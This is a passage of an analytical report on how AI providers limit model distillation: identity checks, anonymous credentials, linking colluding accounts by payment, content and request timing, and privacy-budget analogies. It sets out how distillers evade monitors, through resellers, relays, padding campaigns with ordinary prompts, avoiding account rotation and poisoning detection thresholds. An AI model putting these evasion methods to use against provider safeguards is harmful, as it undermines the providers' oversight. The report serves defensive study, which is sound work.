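Enforcement also removes individual users. The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally keep accounts with other Western services by disguising their location and paying from abroad, but Claude users who take the same precautions often say that Anthropic suspended them without warning. The article says many people then turn to transfer stations. This may make it harder for a provider to count what each principal receives, because a suspicious account with one user is easier to understand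 than a reseller's account with 40.

Institutional vetting has the most encouraging record, though a short one. In September, Anthropic said that it had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It had traced campaigns by seven Chinese labs against its generally available models since February. The labs may have found the public models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some attempts. Still, a distiller cannot replace a vetted institution as cheaply as a one-dollar account.

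Distillers may also leave a strict provider for another one. When Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, the model's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Claude Fable's safeguards acted on the content of requests, but a distiller could also switch in response to an identity check.

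### Objections to checking identity

Some honest customers cannot pass an identity check, for example because they have no passport, an expired driving licence or only a digital identity card, which both companies refuse. OpenAI also accepts documents only from supported countries. A provider can offer other routes, such as a refundable deposit or a university that vouches for its students, but distillers can try those too. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can't make exceptions.

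Other people have the right documents and still lose access. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. The forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a customer's complaint that the company refused them access after Persona had accepted their ID, without giving a reason or allowing a retry. This is only one person's account, but OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result. Anthropic offers several attempts and a form for people who still fail.

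The number of honest customers wrongly turned away depends on how many people the provider checks. Suppose that 1 percent of honest customers cannot pass. If a provider demands ID from a million honest customers, it will turn away 10,000 of them. If it checks only 10,000 flagged accounts and half belong to honest people, it will turn away 50 honest customers. This is the best argument for selective checks, but distillers can easily abandon flagged accounts.

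Verification also connects a legal name to everything a person asks the model, including questions about their health or employer. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data when Anthropic announced its checks. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are, never trains models on it, and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or in response to valid legal demands. Because of the exception for legal demands, a user who fears a government may not find this very reassuring.

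Stored documents can leak as well. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside vendor might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, which encrypts them, and keeps no copies itself. This leaves fewer copies to steal, but a thief could still target Persona, and SC Media notes that users have criticised its retention policies. A provider could have the images deleted after each check and keep only the result, but it would then have no images to examine if a customer appealed.

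Tighter checks can also harm the people whom agents recruit to pass them. Qian warns that criminals can reuse facial data collected for an AI account to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the person recruited may bear the legal consequences. Resellers and distillers create the demand for verified accounts, but a provider that makes those accounts more valuable should expect more of this harm.

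### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

A provider can enforce one account per person without learning who anyone is. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to connect what a person does at different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

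One way to build it works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, perhaps a government office, which checks that it has not already given that person a credential.
2. The person's phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it, and records only that this person now has a credential.
3. To open an account, the phone combines the secret with the AI company's name to produce a code. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the company that an issuer signed the secret without revealing the secret or its owner.
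4. The company stores the code with the account. If it bans the account and the person returns, the phone produces the same code and the company refuses it.

Because the calculation includes the company's name, the same person has a different code at each company. Someone who stole the codes would get no names or passport photos. The issuer still knows who enrolled, and may hold biometric data, but does not know where anyone uses the credential.

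The rule depends on the issuers. If an AI company accepts credentials from five unconnected issuers, a person who enrols with all five can open five accounts. A replacement credential with a new secret also produces a new code, so a banned user could pretend to have lost the phone holding the old credential to get a new one. An issuer could limit how often it replaces credentials, though this would be hard on people who do lose their phones.

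Cryptographers have also designed tokens that a person can spend anonymously only *k* times per period. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) described such a scheme in *How to Win the Clone Wars*. Suppose that *k* is 100 and the period is one day. For each request, the phone computes a serial number

*S* = *F*(secret, date, *i*)

where *i* is a whole number from 1 to 100, and *F* is a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret. The phone also proves, without revealing *i* or the secret, that *i* is in the permitted range and that an issuer signed the secret. The company records each serial number and refuses any that it has already seen that day. Only 100 exist for each person, so the 101st request has to repeat one. In the 2006 scheme, reusing a number also exposes the cheat's identity.

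The company can therefore enforce a cap of 100 without knowing which requests came from the same person. This protects privacy very well but makes distillers harder to catch. If a thousand suspicious requests arrive, the company cannot tell from the tokens whether they came from ten people or a thousand, and it has no account to ban. The stable code in a personhood credential is better for catching distillers because it lets the company see everything one account does. Anonymous tokens might suit a small free allowance, where the company has less to lose.

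### What one account per person cannot stop

Suppose a provider's identity check ensures that every account belongs to a different real person. A thousand of these people each make 20 exchanges a day under a cap of 100 and let a reseller use the other 80. The reseller can then supply a lab with 80,000 exchanges a day, or 2.4 million in a month, even though every account holder passed the check honestly. Requiring a hardware key would not stop this, because the owners can log in themselves and then let the reseller's requests through. Anonymous tokens would not stop it either, because the owners could sell them.

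Bans would at least be permanent, so the reseller would have to replace each person the provider caught. But the provider would first have to notice that the accounts were serving someone else, which is hard if the reseller takes only a few exchanges a day from each.

A uniqueness check does even less to stop pooling. The twelve researchers who collect 144,000 outputs in six months have one account each, so the check would only confirm what the provider already knew. A private credential might make their pooling harder to notice, because the provider would no longer know that all twelve worked in the same department.

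## Finding accounts that work for the same customer

Linking accounts means using payment details, network addresses, or the timing or content of requests to infer that they serve the same customer. If a provider can do this, it can apply one cap to all of those accounts. Linking might catch real people who rent out their accounts, which a uniqueness check cannot do.

Suppose a distiller has *N* accounts, each capped at *q* exchanges a day, and the provider links a share *r* of them. The linked accounts share one allowance and the others keep their own, so the distiller can collect

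*q* × [1 + *N*(1 − *r*)]

exchanges a day. With 50 accounts and a cap of 100, linking ten accounts reduces the distiller's total only from 5,000 to 4,100. Linking half leaves 2,600, and linking 45 still leaves 600, six times the intended limit. A provider therefore has to find nearly all of a distiller's accounts, and has to keep recognising the replacements.

Wrongly linking accounts hurts honest people. If 40 students in a dormitory share a network address and the provider treats them as one customer, each gets two or three exchanges a day.

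### Payment, network and device records

Providers can most easily use evidence they already collect. Anthropic attributed the campaigns it disclosed in February by matching IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude, but Anthropic still traced it through metadata.

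A single shared detail is usually weak evidence, because most pairs of accounts are unrelated. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to one distiller and the rest are independent. Only about one pair in four million then has a common owner. If such pairs are 1,000 times more likely than others to share a network address, a shared address raises the odds of a common owner to about one in 4,000. If they are also 100,000 times more likely to share a payment card, sharing both raises the odds to about 25 to one in favour. This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but they often are not, since a family may share both a home connection and a card.

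A provider can also limit how many accounts share a detail without deciding who owns them. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that around November 2 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can use the same device or payment card. This raises *c*, the cost of an account, because the distiller needs more cards and devices, but only slightly where virtual cards are cheap.

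Prompts can also link accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic connected Alibaba's accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. A shared prompt is strong evidence if it is long and unusual, but weak evidence if thousands of people have copied it from a public guide.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A provider watching for these signs would probably have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, when they averaged about 860 exchanges a day, but would have missed Moonshot's relay, where accounts averaged about six. Each sign applies to a single account, but once the provider finds a suspicious one, it can look for others with the same card, address or template.

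### Early defences against colluding accounts

Before chatbots were common, most detectors of model extraction examined each customer separately. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured the distances between one customer's successive queries and raised an alarm if those distances did not follow the pattern expected of ordinary use. A distiller who spread the queries over many accounts could leave too few in each for the test to work.

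Kesarwani and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, studied collusion between customers querying decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their monitor estimated how much of the hidden tree a customer could have learned from the answers so far. For colluding customers, it kept summaries of which regions of possible inputs each had explored and used them to estimate the customers' combined coverage.

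This approach suits a limit on total extraction well because it measures what a group could have learned. It is hard to apply to a language model, where nobody can list the possible inputs or say what share of them a customer has covered. The provider also needs to know which accounts to combine. It can't test every combination, because 1,000 accounts form about 500,000 pairs and more than eight trillion groups of five.

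*Bucks for Buckets* (Dubiński, Pawlak, Boenisch and colleagues, 2023) describes B4B, a defence that works without identifying which accounts belong to the same customer. B4B protects encoders, models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, which customers use to train their own programs. It transforms the lists differently for each account. A customer with one account always gets the same transformation, so the customer's program still works, but a distiller with 50 accounts gets 50 incompatible sets of lists. B4B also makes the lists less accurate for any account whose queries cover an unusually large part of the encoder's range.

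Chatbot providers have less room to spoil answers for someone who combines them, because every customer needs a readable and correct answer. A distiller can put correct answers from 50 accounts straight into one training set. Khilar mentions a 2026 method by Diao and colleagues that controls a language model's random choices as it writes, so that answers gathered through many accounts are less useful together. Providers that cannot make combined answers less useful have to find the accounts that work for the same customer.

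### Comparing what accounts ask about

In the October 2026 study that supplied the learning curves quoted earlier, Khilar assumed that the distiller had hidden every payment, network and device link between the accounts, so the provider could see only each account's queries.

Khilar's monitor converts every query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that two algebra questions get similar lists. It combines each account's queries into a topic profile and compares this with what people asked about over the previous four weeks. It looks for a group of accounts whose profiles differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. The monitor raises an alarm if the group stands out more than nearly all the groups found in past weeks without a campaign.

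Khilar used data from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as an account. He inserted 50 colluding accounts into each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, or about 33 each, which was roughly what an ordinary active user sent, so no account was unusual by volume. He developed the monitor on earlier weeks, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

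The table gives the results alongside what the student model that initially lacked the skill gained from 3,000 exchanges of each kind.

| Queries in the campaign | Share of weeks in which Khilar caught it | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems from a public dataset | 86–100%, depending on the detector | 10.4 points |
| The same, with half replaced by ordinary prompts | 50–96% with the best detector | 7.6 points |
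| Problems made to resemble users' own questions | Evaded every detector; tested on the earlier weeks only | 4.4 points |
| Real users' prompts, chosen partly for usefulness | At most 4% with the main detectors | 2.2 points |

False alarms occurred in about 2 percent of tests, twice the rate Khilar had aimed for. Detectors that analyzed each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns.

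Padding a campaign with ordinary prompts defeated two of the three main detectors. Padding makes each account's profile less unusual, but the profile still differs from ordinary traffic in the same direction as the other colluders' profiles. The third detector compares only these directions, and it caught padded campaigns in 50 to 57 percent of weeks in the main test. The rate rose to 89 percent with a different method of converting queries to numbers, and to 96 percent when Khilar examined each week's whole population.

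The campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42 percent of the dataset campaign's gain, which is encouraging for providers because it suggests that avoiding detection makes a campaign less effective. But the figure comes from one very small student and one set of mathematics problems, and a gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 more correct answers out of 400. It also applies only to a student that lacks the skill. Khilar's other small model, which already had the skill, learned just as well from padded or natural-looking prompts.

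Early detection does not necessarily prevent learning either. The dataset campaign typically set off an alarm in its first week, but by then the student had already gained 8.8 points, most of what it gained from 3,000 exchanges. Under a stricter rule, which allowed at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, one detector took three weeks, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points. A large model would probably need far more exchanges, so an alarm in the first week would be more useful against a large lab.

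The main obstacle to using the monitor commercially is the large number of honest accounts. In the tests above, the distiller held 14 to 50 percent of the accounts. When Khilar reduced the distiller's share to between 0.4 and 2.5 percent, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and a useful chance of catching the campaign. In the earlier example of 50 accounts among 100,000, the share is far lower, at 0.05 percent.

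Dividing customers into smaller batches would not help. If a provider split 100,000 accounts at random into batches of 250, there would be an average of one colluding account for every eight batches, leaving no group to find. In a related experiment, the true group of colluders still stood out at every population size Khilar tried, but the monitor picked the wrong accounts. A provider that already knows some of the colluders is therefore much better placed to find the rest. Starting from 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96 to 100 percent of the full set, though he assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size. If a distiller had 50 accounts, linking 48 of them under one cap would cut its daily total from 5,000 queries to 300.

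The monitor's thresholds can also be wrong if the traffic used to set them includes a campaign. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks Khilar used to set the thresholds, the best detector's success rate against it fell from 98 percent to 32 percent, and the other detectors' rates fell almost to zero. He recommends keeping an old, unchanging copy of the reference data beside the current one so that the provider can notice when the thresholds drift.

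### When honest users resemble a campaign

Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. A monitor can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that week's most distinctive group of honest users.

If some honest groups behave exactly like the campaign, they limit how often any test can catch it. Let *α* be the share of campaign-free weeks in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm, and *π* the share in which a matching honest group appears. The provider can catch the campaign in at most *α*/*π* of the weeks in which it runs. If the provider tolerates false alarms in 1 percent of weeks and a matching group appears in 10 percent, it can catch the campaign in at most 10 percent of those weeks. If a matching group appears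 every week, the alarm is no more likely to sound during a campaign than without one.

When the campaign differs slightly from honest traffic, the provider can still find it by collecting evidence for longer. The best possible test takes about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks on average, where *D* measures how different the weekly scores look with and without the campaign. With *α* at 1 percent, a *D* of 0.5 means about nine weeks and a *D* of 0.1 about 46. At 1,640 queries a week, the distiller would have sent 75,000 by then, although many of them would probably be camouflage.

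A distiller with no customers of its own has trouble finding prompts that are both useful and typical. In WildChat, about 1.48 percent of honest queries concerned the mathematics that Khilar's distiller wanted, so 19,680 ordinary queries over twelve weeks would include about 291. Khilar calculates that the distiller could add only about 51 more mathematics queries before a monitor that knew which accounts to watch had enough evidence. Sending four times as many queries overall would only double the number it could add.

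A relay does not have this problem, because its customers write its prompts. If the relayed traffic looks statistically like other users' traffic, no test of content alone can separate them. But it may not look alike, since an account that carries several customers' work might change subjects more often than a single person would, and a lab might forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so his results don't show how well a monitor would do against Moonshot's.

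The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. By one of Khilar's measures, it roughly doubled between two periods of the same log, so a provider would have to keep measuring it. The provider would also have to use its own traffic, because thresholds from WildChat, a log of consumer conversations, might be far wrong for businesses using an API.

### Timing requests

A relay whose questions look ordinary still needs software to divide work among its accounts. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a second study published in November, Khilar (2026) tested whether this software leaves a pattern in the times when requests arrive and answers finish, which every provider can record.

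Suppose 40 independent people each have a request in progress a fifth of the time. On average eight accounts are busy, but the number usually varies between about five and eleven. Now suppose one program runs eight workers that take turns using the 40 accounts. Whenever a worker finishes on one account, it soon starts on another, so the number of busy accounts stays close to eight. Khilar measures this with the ratio

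*R* = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of the variances of the individual accounts)

which is about 1 for independent users and close to 0 for the eight workers. Other ways of sharing the work leave different patterns. With a simple rota, for example, accounts that are neighbours on the distiller's list tend to be busy at the same time.

The provider can also estimate the size of the operation. If a group of accounts starts two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds per request, including pauses, about eight workers must be running, however many accounts they use.

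The method is most useful when the provider already knows part of a campaign, perhaps because it recognised a template or a stolen card. Starting from 20 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked the other accounts by how closely their timing matched. He tested this on a live system with 742 accounts and on logs from a commercial service with between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts. Within 20 minutes, the ranking reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several common ways of sharing out work. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

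Even at 0.92, about 240 of 3,000 outsiders would rank above the average campaign account. At 0.99, 30 would. A provider could use such a ranking to decide which accounts to investigate, but not as grounds for banning every account near the top.

On the commercial service's logs, the method left at least 96 percent of random groups of accounts unflagged and correctly classified 10 of the 11 groups that Khilar had inserted. It also found what appear to be two real relays, with 46 and 56 accounts, though one turned up only when he searched again after the planned test. This suggests that timing could catch some relays that a content monitor would miss. Without any known accounts to start from, the method failed to find the rotas he had inserted into these logs.

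Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a program that rotated through its accounts. Campaigns that do not rotate can avoid detection completely. They lose no throughput where the provider's allowances are loose, but where allowances are tight and only a few requests can run at once, they keep 55 to 61 percent of their normal throughput. A per-account cap may therefore still be worth having even if a distiller could easily get around it by rotating accounts, because the distiller must then either rotate visibly or work more slowly.

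A provider can also test whether two accounts are linked by randomly delaying answers on one of them. It flips a secret coin for each request and, on heads, holds back the end of the answer for a fraction of a second. If requests on the second account tend to start late after heads but not after tails, the same worker is probably using both accounts. The provider knows the coin's odds, so it can calculate exactly how likely the pattern is to arise by chance. Honest customers in the test wait slightly longer for some answers.

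### The cost of linking the wrong accounts

Accounts that share software may belong to a legitimate customer rather than a distiller. Khilar included a legitimate company that split one queue of work across ten accounts, and its timing looked just like a distillation campaign's. At OpenAI and Anthropic, keys within one organisation already share a limit, so the problem arises mainly when a company has several organisations, perhaps one for each department or client. A provider could let such a company declare its accounts in advance and give them a suitable shared limit.

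Teams that test models are also easy to mistake for distillers because both send large numbers of standard questions. In the later weeks of Khilar's October study, the best detector always flagged a team running a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts, and it flagged a team using three accounts in 34 percent of weeks. The detector measures whether accounts change subject together and has no data on how anyone uses the answers.

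Khilar also proposed slowing a suspected group at random times to see whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time. A full test took twelve weeks.

A test with small error rates can still flag more honest accounts than dishonest ones. Suppose it correctly flags 90 percent of distillers' accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of honest ones. If 50 of 100,000 accounts belong to a distiller, the provider will flag 45 of them and about 100 honest accounts, so fewer than a third of the flagged accounts will be the distiller's. A provider should therefore look for further evidence before it bans anyone, and a reduced allowance is a better first response than a ban.

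NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful as training data. A customer who is wrongly suspected may then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas one whose account is banned can at least appeal. If a provider uses this method at all, it should probably reserve it for accounts with very strong evidence against them, and not use it on every account that shares a network with a suspect.

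Honest users do report losing accounts in large bans. According to 机器之心, many people said on social media on November 8 that OpenAI had closed their accounts, some without an email. Many of them had resold free credit, shared accounts or used student discounts, but others said they had only used ChatGPT themselves, in one case to read academic papers. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared, and nobody can check most of these reports, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate.

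Comparing everyone's queries also creates a privacy risk. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that safety filters around a model can leak information that the model itself would not. One example was a filter that remembers past queries and blocks new ones that look too similar. An outsider can guess what somebody else asked, send that guess as a query, and see whether the filter blocks it.

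A monitor that links accounts by content could leak information in the same way. Suppose it immediately restricts any account whose prompts resemble a known group's. A rival could send prompts about a company's unreleased product and learn from the restriction that other people had been asking about it. The provider can make this harder by delaying its response, basing it on many queries and not telling customers which queries caused it. Withholding that information also makes it harder for an honest customer to appeal.

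### What Anthropic and OpenAI have achieved

The companies have data and methods that outside researchers lack, and their results look much better than Khilar's. Most strikingly, Anthropic claims that it reduced what distillers extracted by 90 to 99 percent. But according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company measured "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". This counts how much of Claude's private reasoning they obtained, so the number of ordinary answers may have fallen by much less.

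*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes several measures behind the result, only some of which depend on finding accounts.

| Measure | Does it depend on finding a distiller's accounts? |
|---|---|
| Banning tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack | Yes |
| Giving lower limits to accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning | Yes, one at a time |
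| Blocking requests that try to extract reasoning | No |
| Preventing new API accounts from editing the conversation before Claude's reasoning | No |
| Letting only the organisation that made a request reuse the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| Charging for blocked requests | No |

Most of this would work even if the provider could not link any accounts. The rule for Sonnet 5.5 also makes it harder to combine accounts, because a distiller can't collect protected reasoning through one organisation and then unlock it through another.

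In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a set of real programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Protecting the reasoning therefore makes each exchange less useful to a distiller. But the summaries were evidently still good training material, so the provider still has a reason to limit how many exchanges the distiller gets.

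Quick bans can raise a distiller's cost per exchange if they leave part of each account's allowance unused. With a daily cap of 100 exchanges, a distiller could use the full allowance before a ban two hours later. If the provider releases the allowance evenly through the day, a one-dollar account yields only about eight exchanges before the ban, which adds 12 cents to the cost of each. A provider that bans within hours should therefore set hourly caps as well as daily ones.

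Khilar attributes a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent to Anthropic's account bans, whereas 许 attributes it to the system that blocks individual requests. The second reading seems more likely, because Anthropic also uses the 0.1 percent threshold to decide when it may charge for a blocked request. At 0.1 percent, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary requests would have about one blocked. If the same rate applied to bans, a provider with a million honest accounts would wrongly close 1,000 of them.

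Anthropic also refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, giving up what it called meaningful revenue. A provider that is short of money may be slow to look for linked accounts when those accounts are paying customers.

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, which OpenAI normally keeps private. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By July 28 it had identified 15,000 suspicious users and fully disrupted the campaign.

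Those 4,000 users sent an average of four such prompts each over two days. No usable cap would have stopped them, and volume monitors would probably have missed them too. OpenAI found them because their requests followed an unusual pattern, which is easier to recognise than ordinary questions about mathematics or code. It banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw the campaign exploited. The fix was probably the most durable measure, since it also applies to accounts OpenAI never found.

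OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. CyberScoop notes that the company published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to say more, citing security. A provider can enforce a shared cap once it knows that accounts work together, but it needs much better evidence to name the company behind them, and that evidence often consists of signals it wants to keep secret from distillers.

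In November OpenAI published more results in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measure how well a model resists an attack, so they give no information about linking accounts.

*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI closes whole networks of accounts when it finds them, and has banned between several thousand and tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week. At a dollar each, replacing 30,000 accounts a week would cost $30,000, which a large lab could afford. Closing a whole network should still do more damage than banning its accounts one by one, because the distiller loses all of that capacity at once and may not know which shared detail exposed the network.

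Neither company has published the share of a campaign's accounts that it found, which is the figure a provider would most need to judge how well linking accounts works. A provider could estimate this share by having a separate team run a test campaign through accounts unknown to its detection team, then counting how many the detection team catches.

### Combining evidence from several companies

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese labs deliberately spread their work across companies and access routes, and their software switches automatically when one route stops working. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see. A distiller that sends 20 exchanges a day through each of five companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, but a payment card or network address that appears at all five could expose it.

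AI companies already do some of this. Anthropic has used other companies' observations to support its attributions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same flaw as its own, and gave information about its case to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share safety information. Information about a flaw is the easiest kind to share because it lets every company fix the flaw without identifying any customers.

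Lists of suspicious cards, addresses and accounts carry more risk. If one company wrongly flags a customer and four others act on the list, that customer may lose access to five services. The companies could reduce this risk by treating a shared entry as a reason to investigate and banning the customer only if they find evidence of their own. They would also have to exchange entries quickly, because a list that arrives a week late is of little use against accounts that last five days. Payment cards and a company's servers may stay in use for longer.

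## Setting budgets for projects, institutions and the whole model

The provider of an approved research programme can decide in advance who shares a query allowance, so it doesn't have to infer which accounts belong together. It can set one allowance for each project, for each university or company, or for the whole model, in which case everyone who uses the model draws on the same total.

Suppose 60 researchers work in 15 projects of four, and each person may collect 2,000 outputs a month. The provider is considering two more monthly caps, 4,000 outputs for each project and 40,000 for the whole model. The table shows the most each group could collect in a month.

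| Limits in force | One project | Three projects together | All 15 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 per person | 8,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Per-person and project caps | 4,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Per-person and model caps | 8,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| All three | 4,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |

The project cap halves what colluding projects can take. The model cap holds even if all sixty researchers pool all their queries, but it doesn't determine how the 40,000 queries are divided. If ten projects take 4,000 each, the twenty researchers in the other five projects get none until the next month.

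### How differential privacy adds up losses

Organisations that answer questions about personal data have a similar problem, because each answer can reveal a little more about the people in the data. Differential privacy is a way to measure and limit this loss of privacy. It adds random noise to the answers, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's records were in the data.

The parameter epsilon (*ε*) sets how well this works. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one leaves out a single person's records. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

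Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A small *ε* means that one person's records barely change the probability of any answer. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, show how this limits a test for whether someone is in the data. If the test has a 5 percent chance of flagging a person who is absent, it has at most an e^*ε* × 5 percent chance of flagging a person who is present. That limit is about 8 percent when *ε* is 0.5 and 14 percent when it is 1. When *ε* is 3, it exceeds 100 percent and so no longer restricts the test.

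Losses add up across queries. If a system answers *k* queries with losses *ε*₁ to *ε*ₖ, then all the answers together satisfy differential privacy with

*ε* = *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₖ

This rule is called basic composition. More elaborate theorems give a smaller total, but the total still grows with the number of queries, so the data owner has to set a budget and stop answering queries when it runs out.

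Basic composition depends only on the answers, not on who asked for them. Suppose four analysts each have a budget of 0.5. Alone, each is subject to the 8 percent limit above. If they share their answers, their combined *ε* can reach 2 and the limit rises to 37 percent. For example, they can all ask the same question and average the four independently noisy answers, which halves the noise. A single analyst who asked four times could do the same, so the system has to treat colluding analysts as one.

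Kifer and colleagues, who were advising on a Facebook project to share data with social scientists, describe two ways to set the budget. One is a single budget for all users, which is safer because its guarantee holds even if everyone shares everything, but many independent groups will use it up quickly. The other is a separate budget for each group, with a contract that forbids the groups from sharing what they find. The overall guarantee then depends partly on the groups following the contract.

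Designers of real systems have chosen between separate and shared budgets according to how far they trust the users. *PSI (Ψ)* (Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned tool for exploring sensitive research data. Identifiable, accountable analysts would each get a budget, on the assumption that they would not collude or create phony accounts, while members of the public would share one. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a commercial system that gives each analyst a separate budget, again assuming no collusion, and mentions that analysts at the same company could share one instead.

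### Dividing a privacy budget among analysts

When analysts share a budget, somebody has to decide how to divide it. *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three analysts who are each entitled to a third. Alice and Bob both want the number of US COVID-19 deaths in each of 11 age groups, while Carol wants only the total. If the system answers them separately, Alice and Bob each get an expected error of 198 people and Carol gets 18. If an existing method answers all the questions together, everyone gets an error of 22, which is far better for Alice and Bob but slightly worse for Carol.

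Pujol and colleagues construct methods for sharing a privacy budget that meet three conditions. No analyst does worse by sharing than by using their own share alone, a newcomer who brings a share does not make the others worse off, and the method adapts to the questions analysts ask. All analysts see the same release, which stays within one total *ε*, so collusion cannot push the privacy loss above that total. But the methods do not limit each analyst to a third of it.

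Questions usually arrive one at a time, which makes fairness between analysts harder. *Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering* (Pujol, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows that the order of the questions then matters, and that existing methods become less fair as more of the questions come from one analyst. It also proves that a system can answer only a limited number of queries if every analyst must do at least as well as they would alone. Choosing at random which analyst may ask next avoids this limit.

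*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) limits the privacy loss to each analyst as well as the total. It makes one hidden, noisy summary of the data and adds more noise to produce a version for each analyst. Suppose Alice's version has an *ε* of 0.5 and Bob's has 0.3. Their combined loss is only 0.5, because both versions come from a hidden summary with an *ε* of 0.5. With independent noise, it could reach 0.8. Each analyst stays within a personal limit if they do not collude, and the combined loss stays within the overall limit even if they all do.

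Zhang and He also consider the case where only some analysts might collude. The administrator draws a graph connecting any two analysts who might collude, and gives each connected group a full budget. This lets the groups ask more questions in total, but if 15 groups unexpectedly share their answers, the loss can be 15 times the budget.

Separate budgets can fail even without collusion. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their advertisements lead to sales. The user's browser keeps a privacy budget for each advertiser. The paper proved that one advertiser can learn more than its budget allows without colluding with anyone. For example, other advertisers' results may affect which advertisements people see, which changes the data that the first advertiser later measures. Publication can have a similar effect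 in a research programme.

Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that covers all advertisers, but this lets an attacker use up the budget and leave nothing for honest advertisers. In one of their examples, the browser's total is 4 and each website may use 0.5, so somebody who registers eight fake websites and sends a visitor through them can exhaust the budget in a single visit. They propose limiting how much each site can use and how many new sites can draw on the budget after one user action. The draft standard has adopted these limits.

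### Why the theorems don't set a distillation budget

Differential privacy hides what is particular to one person and lets analysts learn general patterns. A distiller wants those patterns, such as how to solve an algebra problem, so a system could protect every individual in the teacher's training data and still reveal everything the distiller needs to train a student model.

No comparable theorem appears to limit what a student learns from *n* answers. Three projects with 4,000 outputs each hold at most 12,000 between them, but the amount a student learns from those outputs can't be added up in the same way. Khilar's small students, for example, gained much less from later exchanges than from the first ones.

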